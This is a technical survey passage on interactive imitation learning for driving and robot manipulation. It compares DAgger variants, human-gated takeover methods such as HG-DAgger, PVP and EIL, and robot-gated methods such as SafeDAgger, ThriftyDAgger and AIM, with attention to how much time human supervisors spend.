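In the MuJoCo tests, the budget was 400 labels for the two easier tasks and 1,200 for the other two, with an eighth, a quarter or half of it going to demonstrations. When interactive labels cost twice as much as ordinary ones, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable split did better than either pure method on all four tasks. But a full episode had 1,000 steps, so behaviour cloning with 400 labels was trained on less than half of one demonstration. The tests show which method learns faster from very little data, and are less informative for a developer who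 already has dozens of demonstrations.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

In the table, the advantage of interaction disappears as the recovery cost rises. The formula suggests that the guaranteed saving is largest where mistakes are harmless and disappears where safety matters most, though Li and Zhang do not test this on real hazards. If one wrong action can destroy everything a run could have earned, then $\mu$ equals $R$ and the ratio falls to $1/C$, so interaction has no guaranteed advantage whatever the value of $C$.

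This is more severe because $\mu$ is defined by the worst action in the worst situation. A car may be able to recover from almost any steering error on an empty road, but a single place on the route where an error is fatal makes $\mu$ large. Raising the penalty for a crash does not help, since it increases $R$ along with $\mu$.

Interaction can perform well despite a weak guarantee, because the learner may seldom choose the fatal action, which would keep its average loss far below the bound. The evidence from driving is mixed. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared DAgger with behaviour cloning in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, using a trained network as the expert. DAgger did no better than cloning, which they attribute to the difficulty of recovering from mistakes in risky settings. But they also note that the expert was very consistent and the input fairly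 simple, which would have helped cloning. In six Atari games, where most mistakes are easier to repair, DAgger did better than cloning overall.

Liu and colleagues propose a method, AdapMen, whose bound does not contain $\mu$. The expert takes control whenever the learner's chosen action would lose more than a threshold $p$ compared with the expert's. The loss is then at most

$$pH + d\,\varepsilon H^2,$$

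where $d$ is the share of steps at which the learner's action exceeds the threshold. If large losses are rare enough, a suitable threshold makes the total grow roughly in proportion to $H$. The difficulty is that the method compares the learner's action with the expert's at every step. A trained network can supply those actions all day, but a person would have to drive continuously to do so, and the expert-involved steps would not fall at all.

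Li and Zhang's other example suggests a more practical way to combine demonstrations with interactive labels. An expert travels along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the expert drifts onto a safe slope and climbs back. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never enters, so a policy cloned from demonstrations never learns how to leave and gets stuck there. STAGGER, which starts with no demonstrations, keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a few interactive labels. In a simulation with runs of 100 steps, WARM-STAGGER with 800 initial demonstration labels worked much better than either cloning or STAGGER alone. The example is artificial, but it seems sound to use demonstrations where a mistake would be fatal and to let the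 learner explore only where it can recover.

### When the expert is a person

Most of these bounds describe an expert who answers instantly and never tires or makes mistakes. When Liu and colleagues replaced the trained network that served as the expert in MetaDrive with a human driver, behaviour cloning's performance fell by 75% and AdapMen's fell by less.

Expert error is by itself a reason to collect labels interactively. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about language models, studies an expert who errs at random in a fixed share of steps. The number of recorded demonstrations a learner needs to match what the expert would achieve without those errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. With interactive labels and a known pattern of errors, the number of rounds grows at most with the square of the horizon. One intuition for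 the exponential growth is that long demonstrations are rarely free of errors. An expert who errs in 1% of steps completes 1,000 steps without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Sriraman and colleagues assume that the expert makes errors at the same rate when labeling interactively as when demonstrating, but Laskey and colleagues found that people's labels can differ a lot from the commands they give when in control. If interactive labels contain more errors than demonstrations, interactive labeling loses part of its theoretical advantage. Delay adds systematic errors, because a late label is wrong in the same direction each time the car enters a bend.

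Fatigue affects $C$ as well as the quality of the labels. Li and Zhang treat $C$ as a constant, but the thousandth isolated image probably takes more effort to judge than the tenth. $C$ also depends on how the expert gives the labels. Suppose ordinary driving yields ten labels a second, or 0.1 seconds of the driver's time each. If an isolated image takes ten seconds to understand and label, $C$ is 100, which cancels the advantage in a task with $R = 1{,}000$ and $\mu = 10$. If the driver instead spends ten seconds taking in the situation and then steers for five, those 15 seconds yield 50 labels at 0.3 seconds each, and $C$ is only 3.

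Li and Zhang acknowledge in a footnote that correcting a short segment may be cheaper than labelling each situation in it separately, but they leave estimating the costs to future work. Neighbouring labels are nearly alike, so a policy learns less from 50 labels in one correction than from 50 labels from separate runs. Li and Zhang's bounds do not quantify this difference.

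## What does it cost to have a person watch and take over?

Human-gated learning requires a person to supervise the policy throughout the run, even when the policy needs no help. Drivers know what they are about to do, but a supervisor has to guess what the policy will do next, judge whether it will end badly, and take the wheel while there is still room to recover.

Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger with an experiment in which a car drove past stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart in randomly chosen lanes. At 4–5 metres per second, the speed in one of the simulated tests, it reached another car every six to eight seconds. On the real car, the expert took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Kelly and colleagues note in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

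Kelly and colleagues started each method with 10,000 labels of ordinary driving, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because its policy seldom needed correcting. In tests on the real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never hit anything or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. But the DAgger and cloned policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

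The timing of the takeovers also helped identify where the policy was more likely to crash. The policy consisted of several networks, and Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed each time the expert stepped in. They averaged this "doubt" over the last quarter of the takeovers to get a threshold. The policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from positions with doubt above the threshold as when it started from positions below it. A gate that calls the expert automatically could use such a threshold.

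### Learning when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger discards every step that the person does not drive. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also use the steps at which the person could have stepped in and didn't. Their method (EIL) learns a cost for every action in every situation, and the policy picks the cheapest action. The training data constrain the cost in three ways:

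- Actions that the person let pass must cost less than a fixed threshold.
- Actions in the last 15 steps before a takeover, or about 3 metres of driving, must cost more than the threshold.
- While the person drives, the person's action must cost less than any alternative.

Without the first two constraints, a policy can learn to recover perfectly from bad states and still keep entering them. Spencer and colleagues construct an example in which one of two turns always leads to a bad state. A policy that takes that turn and then recovers as the expert would makes no errors on HG-DAgger's data, but the expert has to intervene every time.

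On a real car at one-tenth scale, EIL needed more human driving than HG-DAgger to learn a right turn without collisions. It took 311 steps of human driving out of 1,120 in total, compared with 223 out of 560 for HG-DAgger. But EIL drove more smoothly. After the same number of training rounds, its policy scored 0.0135 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0217 for the HG-DAgger policy and 0.0114 for the human driver. In simulation, where a program played the expert, EIL needed the fewest expert labels.

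Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the simulated expert stepped in. An expert who reacted to every small flaw supplied more labels than necessary and kept the learner out of situations it needed to learn from. An expert who rarely reacted taught it too little. In a separate racing game, an expert with inconsistent standards limited how well the learner could perform.

Real people are not very consistent about when they take over. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same at moments of takeover as at all other moments. Recent progress differed, since people tended to step in after the robot had been stuck or losing ground for a while. A person who does nothing may therefore be waiting, and EIL can count some bad actions as acceptable if its 15-step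 window is too short.

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) correct for drivers' slow reactions in a cruise control that learns their preferred speeds on a particular route. Their algorithm extends each pedal intervention back in time by up to three seconds, then averages the result with the original speed profile because drivers tend to overreact. In a simulator study of 43 drivers, interventions were in effect 54.68% of the time with the ordinary system and 22.97% with the learning one. Part of this drop came from the learning system storing speed settings that drivers otherwise had to re-enter on each drive. Pedal use alone fell from 22.32% to 12.04% of the time. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so practice may also have contributed. The system also learned accidental interventions,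 which the affected drivers found hard to undo.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, adapt a technique from *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their method, PVP, keeps the machinery but needs no reward. A network learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the policy chooses the action with the highest score. Whenever the person has control, the computer records both the person's action and the one the learner would have taken. Training then pushes the first score towards +1 and the second towards −1 by minimising

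$$\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-1\bigr)^2+\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{learner}})+1\bigr)^2.$$

Most steps contain no takeover and so have no such target. For these, PVP uses *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the score of an action to fit the scores available one step later:

$$Q(s,a)\approx\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An action that leads directly to a situation whose best action scores 1 gets a score of 0.99, and one ten steps earlier gets about 0.90, so a few takeovers influence the scores of many other steps. When Peng and colleagues switched this part off, the success rate in their main experiment fell from 0.857 to 0.220.

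Simply giving the learner a reward of +1 for each human action does not work. In a preliminary experiment, the learner learned to collect the most reward by driving so badly that the person always had to take over.

In the main experiment, real people used a keyboard to take over driving in the MetaDrive simulator, with heavy traffic and obstacles. Peng and colleagues compared PVP with HG-DAgger and two other human-gated methods. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) imitates the person and gives extra weight to the takeovers. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), like PVP, learns scores from takeovers, but doesn't keep them within fixed limits. TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned from a reward with no person present.

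| Method | Steps driven by a person | All training steps | Crashes in training | Success rate in tests | Crashes per test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 (by the people recording) | 0.073 | 2.17 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 0.045 | 1.98 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 0.465 | 1.46 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 0.139 | 1.65 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 76.8 | 0.857 | 0.90 |
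| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | about 1,740 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

PVP had the highest success rate of these methods and, among those that used a person, needed the least human driving. PVP's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.04, but the figures for HG-DAgger, IWR and HACO have no error bars because Peng and colleagues did not have enough human time to repeat those runs as often. The gap between PVP and IWR is probably too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the weaker methods is less certain. All the scores come from the best version saved during training, so every method looks somewhat better than it is.

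The saving is smaller when watching counts as work. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so the steps convert directly into minutes:

| Method | Driving | Only watching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50 min | 0 min | 50 min |
| HG-DAgger | 65 min | 20 min | 85 min |
| PVP | 24 min | 42 min | 67 min |

Compared with HG-DAgger, PVP reduced the person's driving by 63% but their total time by only 22%, and the time they spent just watching doubled. PVP also took a third more of the person's time than recording demonstrations did, but the extra quarter of an hour was worthwhile because the policy cloned from those demonstrations drove so badly.

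The crash figures also need adjusting for training length. TD3 had more than 20 times as many crashes as PVP during training, but it trained for 25 times as long. Per 1,000 steps, TD3 had 1.7 crashes and PVP had 1.9. Every step in which the car is touching something counts as a crash, so a long scrape counts several times. TD3's average includes a long period after it had learned to drive fairly well, so its early steps were probably more dangerous than PVP's. Still, PVP's lower crash total seems to come mostly from shorter training rather than from a person preventing crashes minute by minute.

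The finished PVP policy was also unsafe. It averaged 0.9 crashes per run, almost twice as many as TD3 and more than twice the human drivers' average of 0.39. "Success" here means only reaching the destination.

PVP's low use of human driving also depends on the set-up. With a gamepad instead of a keyboard, it needed only 7,400 human steps and reached a success rate of 0.92. HACO's success rate fell to zero with the gamepad, apparently because people pushed the stick to its limits and HACO learned extreme actions from them. In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP used more human steps than IWR or HACO (6,600 compared with 5,700 and 4,800), though it again had the highest success rate.

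### How tiring the learner is to supervise

Five students with driving licences rated the methods from 1 to 5. "Compliance" meant that the car did what they wanted, and "performance" meant that it learned the task quickly and well. A high "stress" score means, despite the name, that the person felt relaxed.

| | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
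| Performance | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Stress (5 = most relaxed) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

People found HACO the most tiring method to train and PVP the least, although the difference between PVP and IWR isn't meaningful with only five people. HACO took less than half as much human driving as HG-DAgger but tired people more, so counting the steps they drove would have wrongly ranked HACO as the less tiring of the two.

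One cause of the strain was random exploration, the randomness that reinforcement-learning methods usually add to the learner's actions so that it tries new things. Participants told Peng and colleagues that this made the car exhausting to monitor and correct, so PVP always takes the action it scores highest. When the researchers restored the randomness in CARLA tests, the car swayed from side to side, and participants struggled to respond when it suddenly headed off the road. They had to drive 12,300 steps instead of 6,600, and the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.20. Removing the randomness is not enough by itself, though, because doing so in HACO did not improve its success rate.

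### Using one correction several times

Supervising a car would be easier if the screen showed where the car was heading. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) displays the car's predicted path for the next second as a row of dots. If the dots run into another vehicle, the person can take over before the car gets there.

When the person intervenes earlier, the learner no longer reaches the dangerous situations, so it gets no labels there. Cai and colleagues use the prediction to fill this gap. Suppose the learner is heading for a parked car and the person steers left. The method assumes that steering left would also be better than the learner's action in each of the next four predicted situations, which are a tenth of a second apart. Each step of human driving gives five comparisons, one for the actual situation and four for the predicted ones,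 and training makes the person's action more probable relative to the learner's in all five. Training also includes ordinary imitation of the person's actions during takeovers.

With real people in MetaDrive and 10,000 training steps per method, the results were as follows:

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 0.76 |
| PVP | 4,900 | 0.46 |
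| IWR | 5,200 | 0.23 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 |
| EIL | 6,900 | 0.01 |

The session took 12 minutes. All five methods involved the person for the same 10,000 steps, so the higher success rate did not require more of the person's time. PVP scored higher in the earlier experiment, but it had 40,000 steps there.

Success peaked at about four predicted situations and then declined, because the method depends on the correction staying right, and a steering angle that is right now may be wrong half a second later. The predictions came from the simulator, which can run its own traffic forward. In tests with a trained network as the expert, a simple formula that treated all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well (0.78 against 0.81), but only in simulation. Cai and colleagues argue that the display reduces mental effort, but they measured how much people drove, not how tired they were.

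*Training in Deployment* (2026) describes RoboPocket, which applies a similar idea to real robots. RoboPocket shows a person the robot's predicted movements in augmented reality and collects corrections before the robot carries them out. This removes the risk of a late takeover for those movements, but the person still has to inspect them.

### Takeovers and reinforcement learning on real robots

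Imitation alone cannot make a policy much better than the person it copies. Several methods therefore let a real robot practise by reinforcement learning while a person stands by to correct it. *RLIF* (2023) derives the reward from the takeovers, treating each one as a sign that the robot did something wrong. The expert must be able to tell when the task is going badly but need not be especially good at it. However, the robot still has to make mistakes in the real world, and *RLIF* acknowledges that this removes part of the reason for choosing imitation.

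*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the method that newer work is usually compared with. The robot starts from some demonstrations, then practises the task and gets a reward when it succeeds. A person corrects it often at first and less as it improves. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labour cost as high, because the person has to help throughout training. For example, the person may have to step in when the robot keeps moving away from the object because its scores are wrong, or when it explores in a way that would hit an obstacle.

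One source of waste is that HIL-SERL can credit the wrong actions. If the robot fumbles but the task succeeds after the person takes over, the reward also raises the scores of the fumbled actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a fix called PACT in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. PACT looks for the stretch before a takeover where the robot lost progress and lowers the scores of the actions there. They tested it on five tasks with a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations for each.

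| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 min | 63.0 min |
| Human control, estimated | 40 min | 24 min |
| Only watching, estimated | 40 min | 39 min |

The last two rows show estimated hands-on time, which is each task's training time multiplied by its share of human control. If the estimate is right, PACT reduced hands-on time by about 40% and left the time spent watching almost unchanged. Success on assembly, the most difficult task, rose from 10% to 62.5%, but a person still had to be in control for nearly half of the steps.

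These methods differ in how much they rely on the corrections being good. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains a large robot model on demonstrations, its own experience and human corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this recipe for humanoid robots in shops. A network estimates whether each of the robot's actions made things better or worse, but the recipe marks every human correction as good, regardless of the estimate.

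The evidence from real supervisors suggests more caution. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, corrections were worse on average than demonstrations from the same kind of people, and the fully trained policy's action often differed from the person's. Both actions could be reasonable, since a robot can grasp an object from the left or the right, but a mixture of methods is hard to copy, as with the laundry demonstrations. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoids, also treats takeovers as mixed in quality and notes that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot hand jump.

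Q-OIL, proposed by Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives corrections a small bonus instead of treating them as the right answer. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the person did, and its influence fades as takeovers become rarer. If temporal-difference learning passed the bonus back to earlier steps, the robot would learn to get into trouble to earn it. PVP's formula has this weakness in principle, since the best action in a takeover situation scores +1. To avoid it, Q-OIL keeps a second set of scores without the bonus and uses only those to estimate the value of later steps. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

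### When takeovers become rare

All of these methods need the person to keep watching after the policy has become good. Spencer and colleagues concede that supervision still requires alertness, and Peng and colleagues assume a person who stays attentive throughout training. Their own analysis shows how much depends on this. If later steps count slightly less than earlier ones, by the same factor $\gamma$ as before, the expected number of unwanted actions in training is at most

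$$\frac{\kappa+\epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\psi$ is the share of steps that the person drives, $\epsilon$ is the person's own error rate, and $\kappa$ is the share of steps at which the learner does something wrong and nobody steps in. As takeovers become rarer, $\psi$ shrinks and the second term with it. What remains is $\kappa$, the mistakes that the supervisor misses, and people find it hard to stay alert when little happens.

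Each correction also becomes more expensive as takeovers become rarer. If a supervisor costs $25 an hour, each correction costs about 42 cents at 60 takeovers an hour, $25 at one an hour, and $2,500 at one every 100 hours. The same pay then buys very little training data, but the developer has to keep paying for supervision if one of the remaining failures could injure somebody.

The hours a person spends supervising a robot also produce useful work if the robot does a real job while it trains. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised all 1,009 training episodes on three real tasks and took over when the policy failed. Together they completed 98% of the episodes. The episodes they did not complete included mistakes that the operator could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table. Similarly, a driver using cruise control has to watch the road anyway, so the manufacturer gets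 the driver's corrections without paying for the supervision. But a robot that needs its own full-time supervisor saves no labour compared with a person doing the job.

Published figures seldom separate the cost of watching from the cost of taking over. *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, reports a lower intervention ratio than HIL-SERL for a robot fitting a peg into a hole, but the ratio covers only the time under human control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting each cost of supervision separately, along with what triggers a takeover, who may respond and how fast. It warns that otherwise one intervention can count at once as a safety measure, training data and evidence of autonomy.

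People would spend less time watching only if one person looked after several robots, as *Physical AI* (2026) suggests, or if the robot called for help. *UniIntervene* (2026) gives part of the supervisor's job to a trained agent and reports that human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of the time on five real tasks. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), lets such an agent decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, but keeps a person ready to take over for safety.

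## Can the learner decide when to call the expert?

With a good gate, the robot works alone and the person can do something else until the gate calls. If it calls too readily, it interrupts the person unnecessarily, and if it calls too late, the robot can fail with nobody watching. The gate also has to determine when the robot gets control back.

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers worked out the basic designs for gates, the rules that decide when the learner calls the expert. These gates rely on a prediction of how far the learner's action will differ from the expert's, or on an estimate of the learner's uncertainty or its likelihood of failing. They call for help the robot doesn't need and have to be retuned for each task. The gates of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to fix these two faults.

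### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Plain DAgger needs an expert label for every situation the learner reaches. SafeDAgger, from 2016, requests one only where the learner would probably act differently from the expert. Zhang and Cho, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, trained a second network, the *safety classifier*, to predict this. A situation $s$ counts as unsafe if

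$$\lVert \pi(s)-\pi^{*}(s)\rVert^{2}>\tau,$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the learner's steering angle, $\pi^{*}(s)$ is the expert's and $\tau$ is a threshold. The classifier learns from situations that the expert has already labelled, so it can judge new ones without the expert. When its output is "unsafe", the expert drives, and only those situations enter the training data.

Zhang and Cho tested the method in a racing simulator. The expert was a program that could read the position of every car, while the learner had only camera images. They set $\tau$ so that about a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy drove the test tracks perfectly, and it had improved much faster than a policy trained with plain DAgger.

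The SafeDAgger paper reports that DAgger needed up to 39 times as many labels as SafeDAgger. This seems to be the ratio for the last round, in which SafeDAgger used 10,000 labels and DAgger up to 390,000. Over all three rounds, SafeDAgger used 70,000 labels and DAgger at most 1.17 million (three times 390,000), so the overall ratio was at most about 17.

The classifier also worked as a safety device. A policy trained only on demonstrations completed every test lap when the classifier could hand control to the expert, a program that drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. The program took over instantly, but a person needs some warning. In one further run, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results.

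SafeDAgger's rule compares steering angles and ignores braking, so a car that steers correctly towards a stationary lorry without slowing down counts as safe. More generally, disagreement with the expert is a poor measure of danger. As *ThriftyDAgger* points out, a robot hand moving through empty space can stray far from the expert's path without harm, while a much smaller error can spoil a grasp.

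With a single threshold, control also passes back and forth when the predicted disagreement hovers around $\tau$, and each switch takes up the expert's time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) used two thresholds in *LazyDAgger* to avoid this. The expert takes over when the predicted disagreement rises above the higher threshold and keeps control until the disagreement falls below the lower one.

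LazyDAgger's decision to hand control back to the robot is also more reliable than SafeDAgger's. While the expert is in control, the expert's action is known and the robot can compute its own, so the gate can measure the disagreement instead of predicting it. LazyDAgger also adds small random errors to the expert's actions so that the data covers more situations. Hoque and colleagues report about 60% fewer switches than with SafeDAgger, both in simulation and on a real robot that handled fabric.

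### Uncertainty and risk

A gate can also use the learner's uncertainty. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their outputs differ. If five networks output steering angles of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, the standard deviation is about half a degree. If they output −10, 8, 1, −4 and 12 degrees, it is about eight degrees, and the situation is probably unlike anything in the training data.

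The learner may act only if two conditions hold. With $\bar a(s)$ for the networks' average action, $\sigma(s)$ for their standard deviation and $a^{*}$ for the expert's action, *CubeDAgger* (2025) gives the rule as

$$|a^{*}-\bar a(s)|\le\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(s)\le\bar\sigma,$$

where $\Delta$ and $\bar\sigma$ are thresholds. The first condition requires the expert's action at every time step. In this form the method makes training safer, as Menda and colleagues intended, but it gives a human expert no time off. Later comparisons usually keep only the second condition, which the robot can check alone.

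The spread between networks mainly shows whether a situation is unfamiliar. When the task is to thread a ring over a peg, every demonstration reaches the peg, so the networks may agree there even though a tiny error ruins the attempt. ThriftyDAgger therefore adds a second signal, the estimated risk of failure. A network learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for the robot's chance of completing the task if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and risk is $1-Q(s,a)$. A completed task scores 1, and temporal-difference learning passes this score back to earlier steps, as in PVP. Each step back multiplies the score by 0.9999, so a situation 100 steps from certain success still scores 0.99. The gate calls the expert if either novelty (the spread) or risk is too high. The robot gets control back only when its action is close to the expert's and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit.

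The user chooses a budget, such as calls at 1% of time steps, which determines the novelty and risk limits. With a 1% budget, each limit is the value that 99% of the situations visited so far fall below. Since either signal can trigger a call, the total can approach twice the budget. In the ring-and-peg simulation, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

The budget also limits how often the gate calls the expert but not how long each call lasts, and a call can last a long time. The table shows results from 10,000 training steps with a person at the keyboard. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations.

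| Method | Calls or takeovers | Steps driven by the person | Episodes completed in training | Success without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |

With a budget of 1%, ThriftyDAgger had the person driving 42% of the time. This was still less than half of the 10,000 steps that somebody had to watch under HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger also produced the best policy, but it had about 2.4 times as many corrections to learn from as HG-DAgger, so its higher success rate does not prove that it chose better moments to call the expert. Both signals seem necessary, because success fell to 49% when the researchers removed either one.

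The person who watched with HG-DAgger rescued every episode, whereas 10 of ThriftyDAgger's 86 episodes failed. In a simulator those failures cost nothing.

Which gate is cheapest depends on how long it takes to switch. *ThriftyDAgger* defines the burden on the person as

$$B=C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of calls per episode, $I$ is the number of steps the person drives per call, and $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, also in steps. Averages from the successful training episodes give the following burdens:

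| Method | Calls per episode | Steps driven per episode | Burden if $L=0$ | Burden if $L=10$ | Burden if $L=60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 20 | 59 | 253 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 13 | 28 | 101 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 44 | 52 | 96 |

ThriftyDAgger burdens the expert less than SafeDAgger once a switch is equivalent to about eight steps of work, but less than LazyDAgger only when a switch is equivalent to more than about 52. Long, rare interventions suit an expert who has to stop other work and take in an unfamiliar scene, while someone already watching the robot is better suited to short ones.

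ThriftyDAgger's advantage over human gating did not appear in every experiment. On a simulated block-stacking task, its policy succeeded in 52 of 100 runs and HG-DAgger's in 56. On a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which was better. The person also controlled the robot for a similar number of steps, 347 with ThriftyDAgger and 301 with HG-DAgger, out of 1,500.

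### Learning when people step in

Gates based on uncertainty can miss danger in familiar surroundings and can call the expert when there is no danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each from simulated driving. In one, a car in front suddenly turned right and the expert stepped in, but the spread among the networks had not triggered a call. In the other, the spread triggered a call on a bend that the learner could already handle.

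Their method, AIM, learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for how likely an expert would be to step in if the learner took action $a$ in situation $s$. It reuses the idea behind PVP with the signs reversed. For each recorded step of expert driving, training minimises

$$\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{expert}})+1\bigr)^2+f\,\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{learner}})-1\bigr)^2.$$

The expert's own action should score −1, since nobody would correct it. The learner's current action should score +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. In that case $f$ is 1. Otherwise $f$ is 0 and the second term disappears. As the learner improves, $f$ becomes 0 in more situations and the scores there fall.

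The loss also includes a temporal-difference term like PVP's, so that AIM can call the expert before trouble starts. Removing this term lowered the success rate in the main experiment from 0.82 to 0.57.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The expert supervises the first two trips in the ordinary human-gated way, which provides data for the first scores.
2. The learner then drives alone and calls the expert when the score of its action exceeds a threshold $\beta$. This threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores in the situations the learner has driven through.
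3. The expert drives until the squared difference between the two actions is no more than $\epsilon$, which is the average squared difference over all the expert data so far.
4. The learner, the scores and both thresholds are updated, and the learner continues.

Cai and colleagues criticise earlier gates for still calling the expert in situations the learner has mastered. In a simple test with traffic cones and one roadblock, their own gate, AIM, called only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps and not at all after 4,000, while ThriftyDAgger was still calling near them. But AIM's threshold is also a percentile, so about 5% of the stored situations always lie above it. Calls can stop only if the learner gets into such situations less often as it improves.

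In the main MetaDrive experiment, every method had a budget of 2,000 expert-involved steps, and a trained network served as the expert. All the interactive methods learned by plain imitation of the expert's steps, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of when the expert took over.

| Method | Steps driven by the expert | All training steps | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
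| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| PVP (human-gated) | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |
| The expert itself | – | – | 0.84 |

AIM's policy performed almost as well as the expert. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is the most convincing, because both had about the same number of expert steps to learn from and ThriftyDAgger had more practice. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.06 and 0.03, much smaller than the gap of 0.24. AIM also did best in a grid world where the learner had to get through a series of doors (0.63, compared with 0.42 for ThriftyDAgger and 0.20 for HG-DAgger).

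The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on what counts as expert time. Every step of a human-gated method counts, but the time an expert spends waiting for AIM to call does not. AIM could therefore train for 7,700 steps on the budget that HG-DAgger used up in 2,000, and it collected twice as many expert labels.

This way of counting is fair if the expert can leave while the learner drives. At ten steps a second, HG-DAgger's 2,000 steps take 3 minutes 20 seconds and AIM's 7,700 take about 13 minutes. AIM's learner drove alone for nearly ten of those 13 minutes. In a simulator, nobody has to be there during that time, but a real car in training would need a safety driver throughout, so AIM would use almost four times as much human time as HG-DAgger.

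In the same experiment, Cai and colleagues measured how often the learner's action differed from the expert's in situations where the expert braked or turned hard. After 5,000 training steps, the rates for AIM and PVP were nearly equal. This suggests that, for the same amount of driving, AIM learned about as well as PVP, which needs constant supervision, and that its advantage was that the expert spent less time watching.

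Counting expert-involved steps also leaves out the effort of switching control. A trained network can take control for half a second and give it back, but a person called to take over a car in heavy traffic first has to work out what is happening.

### Watching the robot instead of the policy

The gates described so far depend on the learner's own actions or on networks trained alongside it, so they change whenever the policy changes. Some newer gates monitor what happens to the robot, whichever policy is in control.

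Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, compute the region the expert's runs occupy before training begins. For each moment of the task, an ellipsoid encloses the situations the expert is likely to be in, and together the ellipsoids form a tube through time. During training, the gate computes the robot's distance from the centre of the current ellipsoid as a fraction of the ellipsoid's radius. With one pair of thresholds that worked well, the expert takes over when this fraction exceeds 0.8 and hands back control when it falls below 0.5. The learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside the tube.

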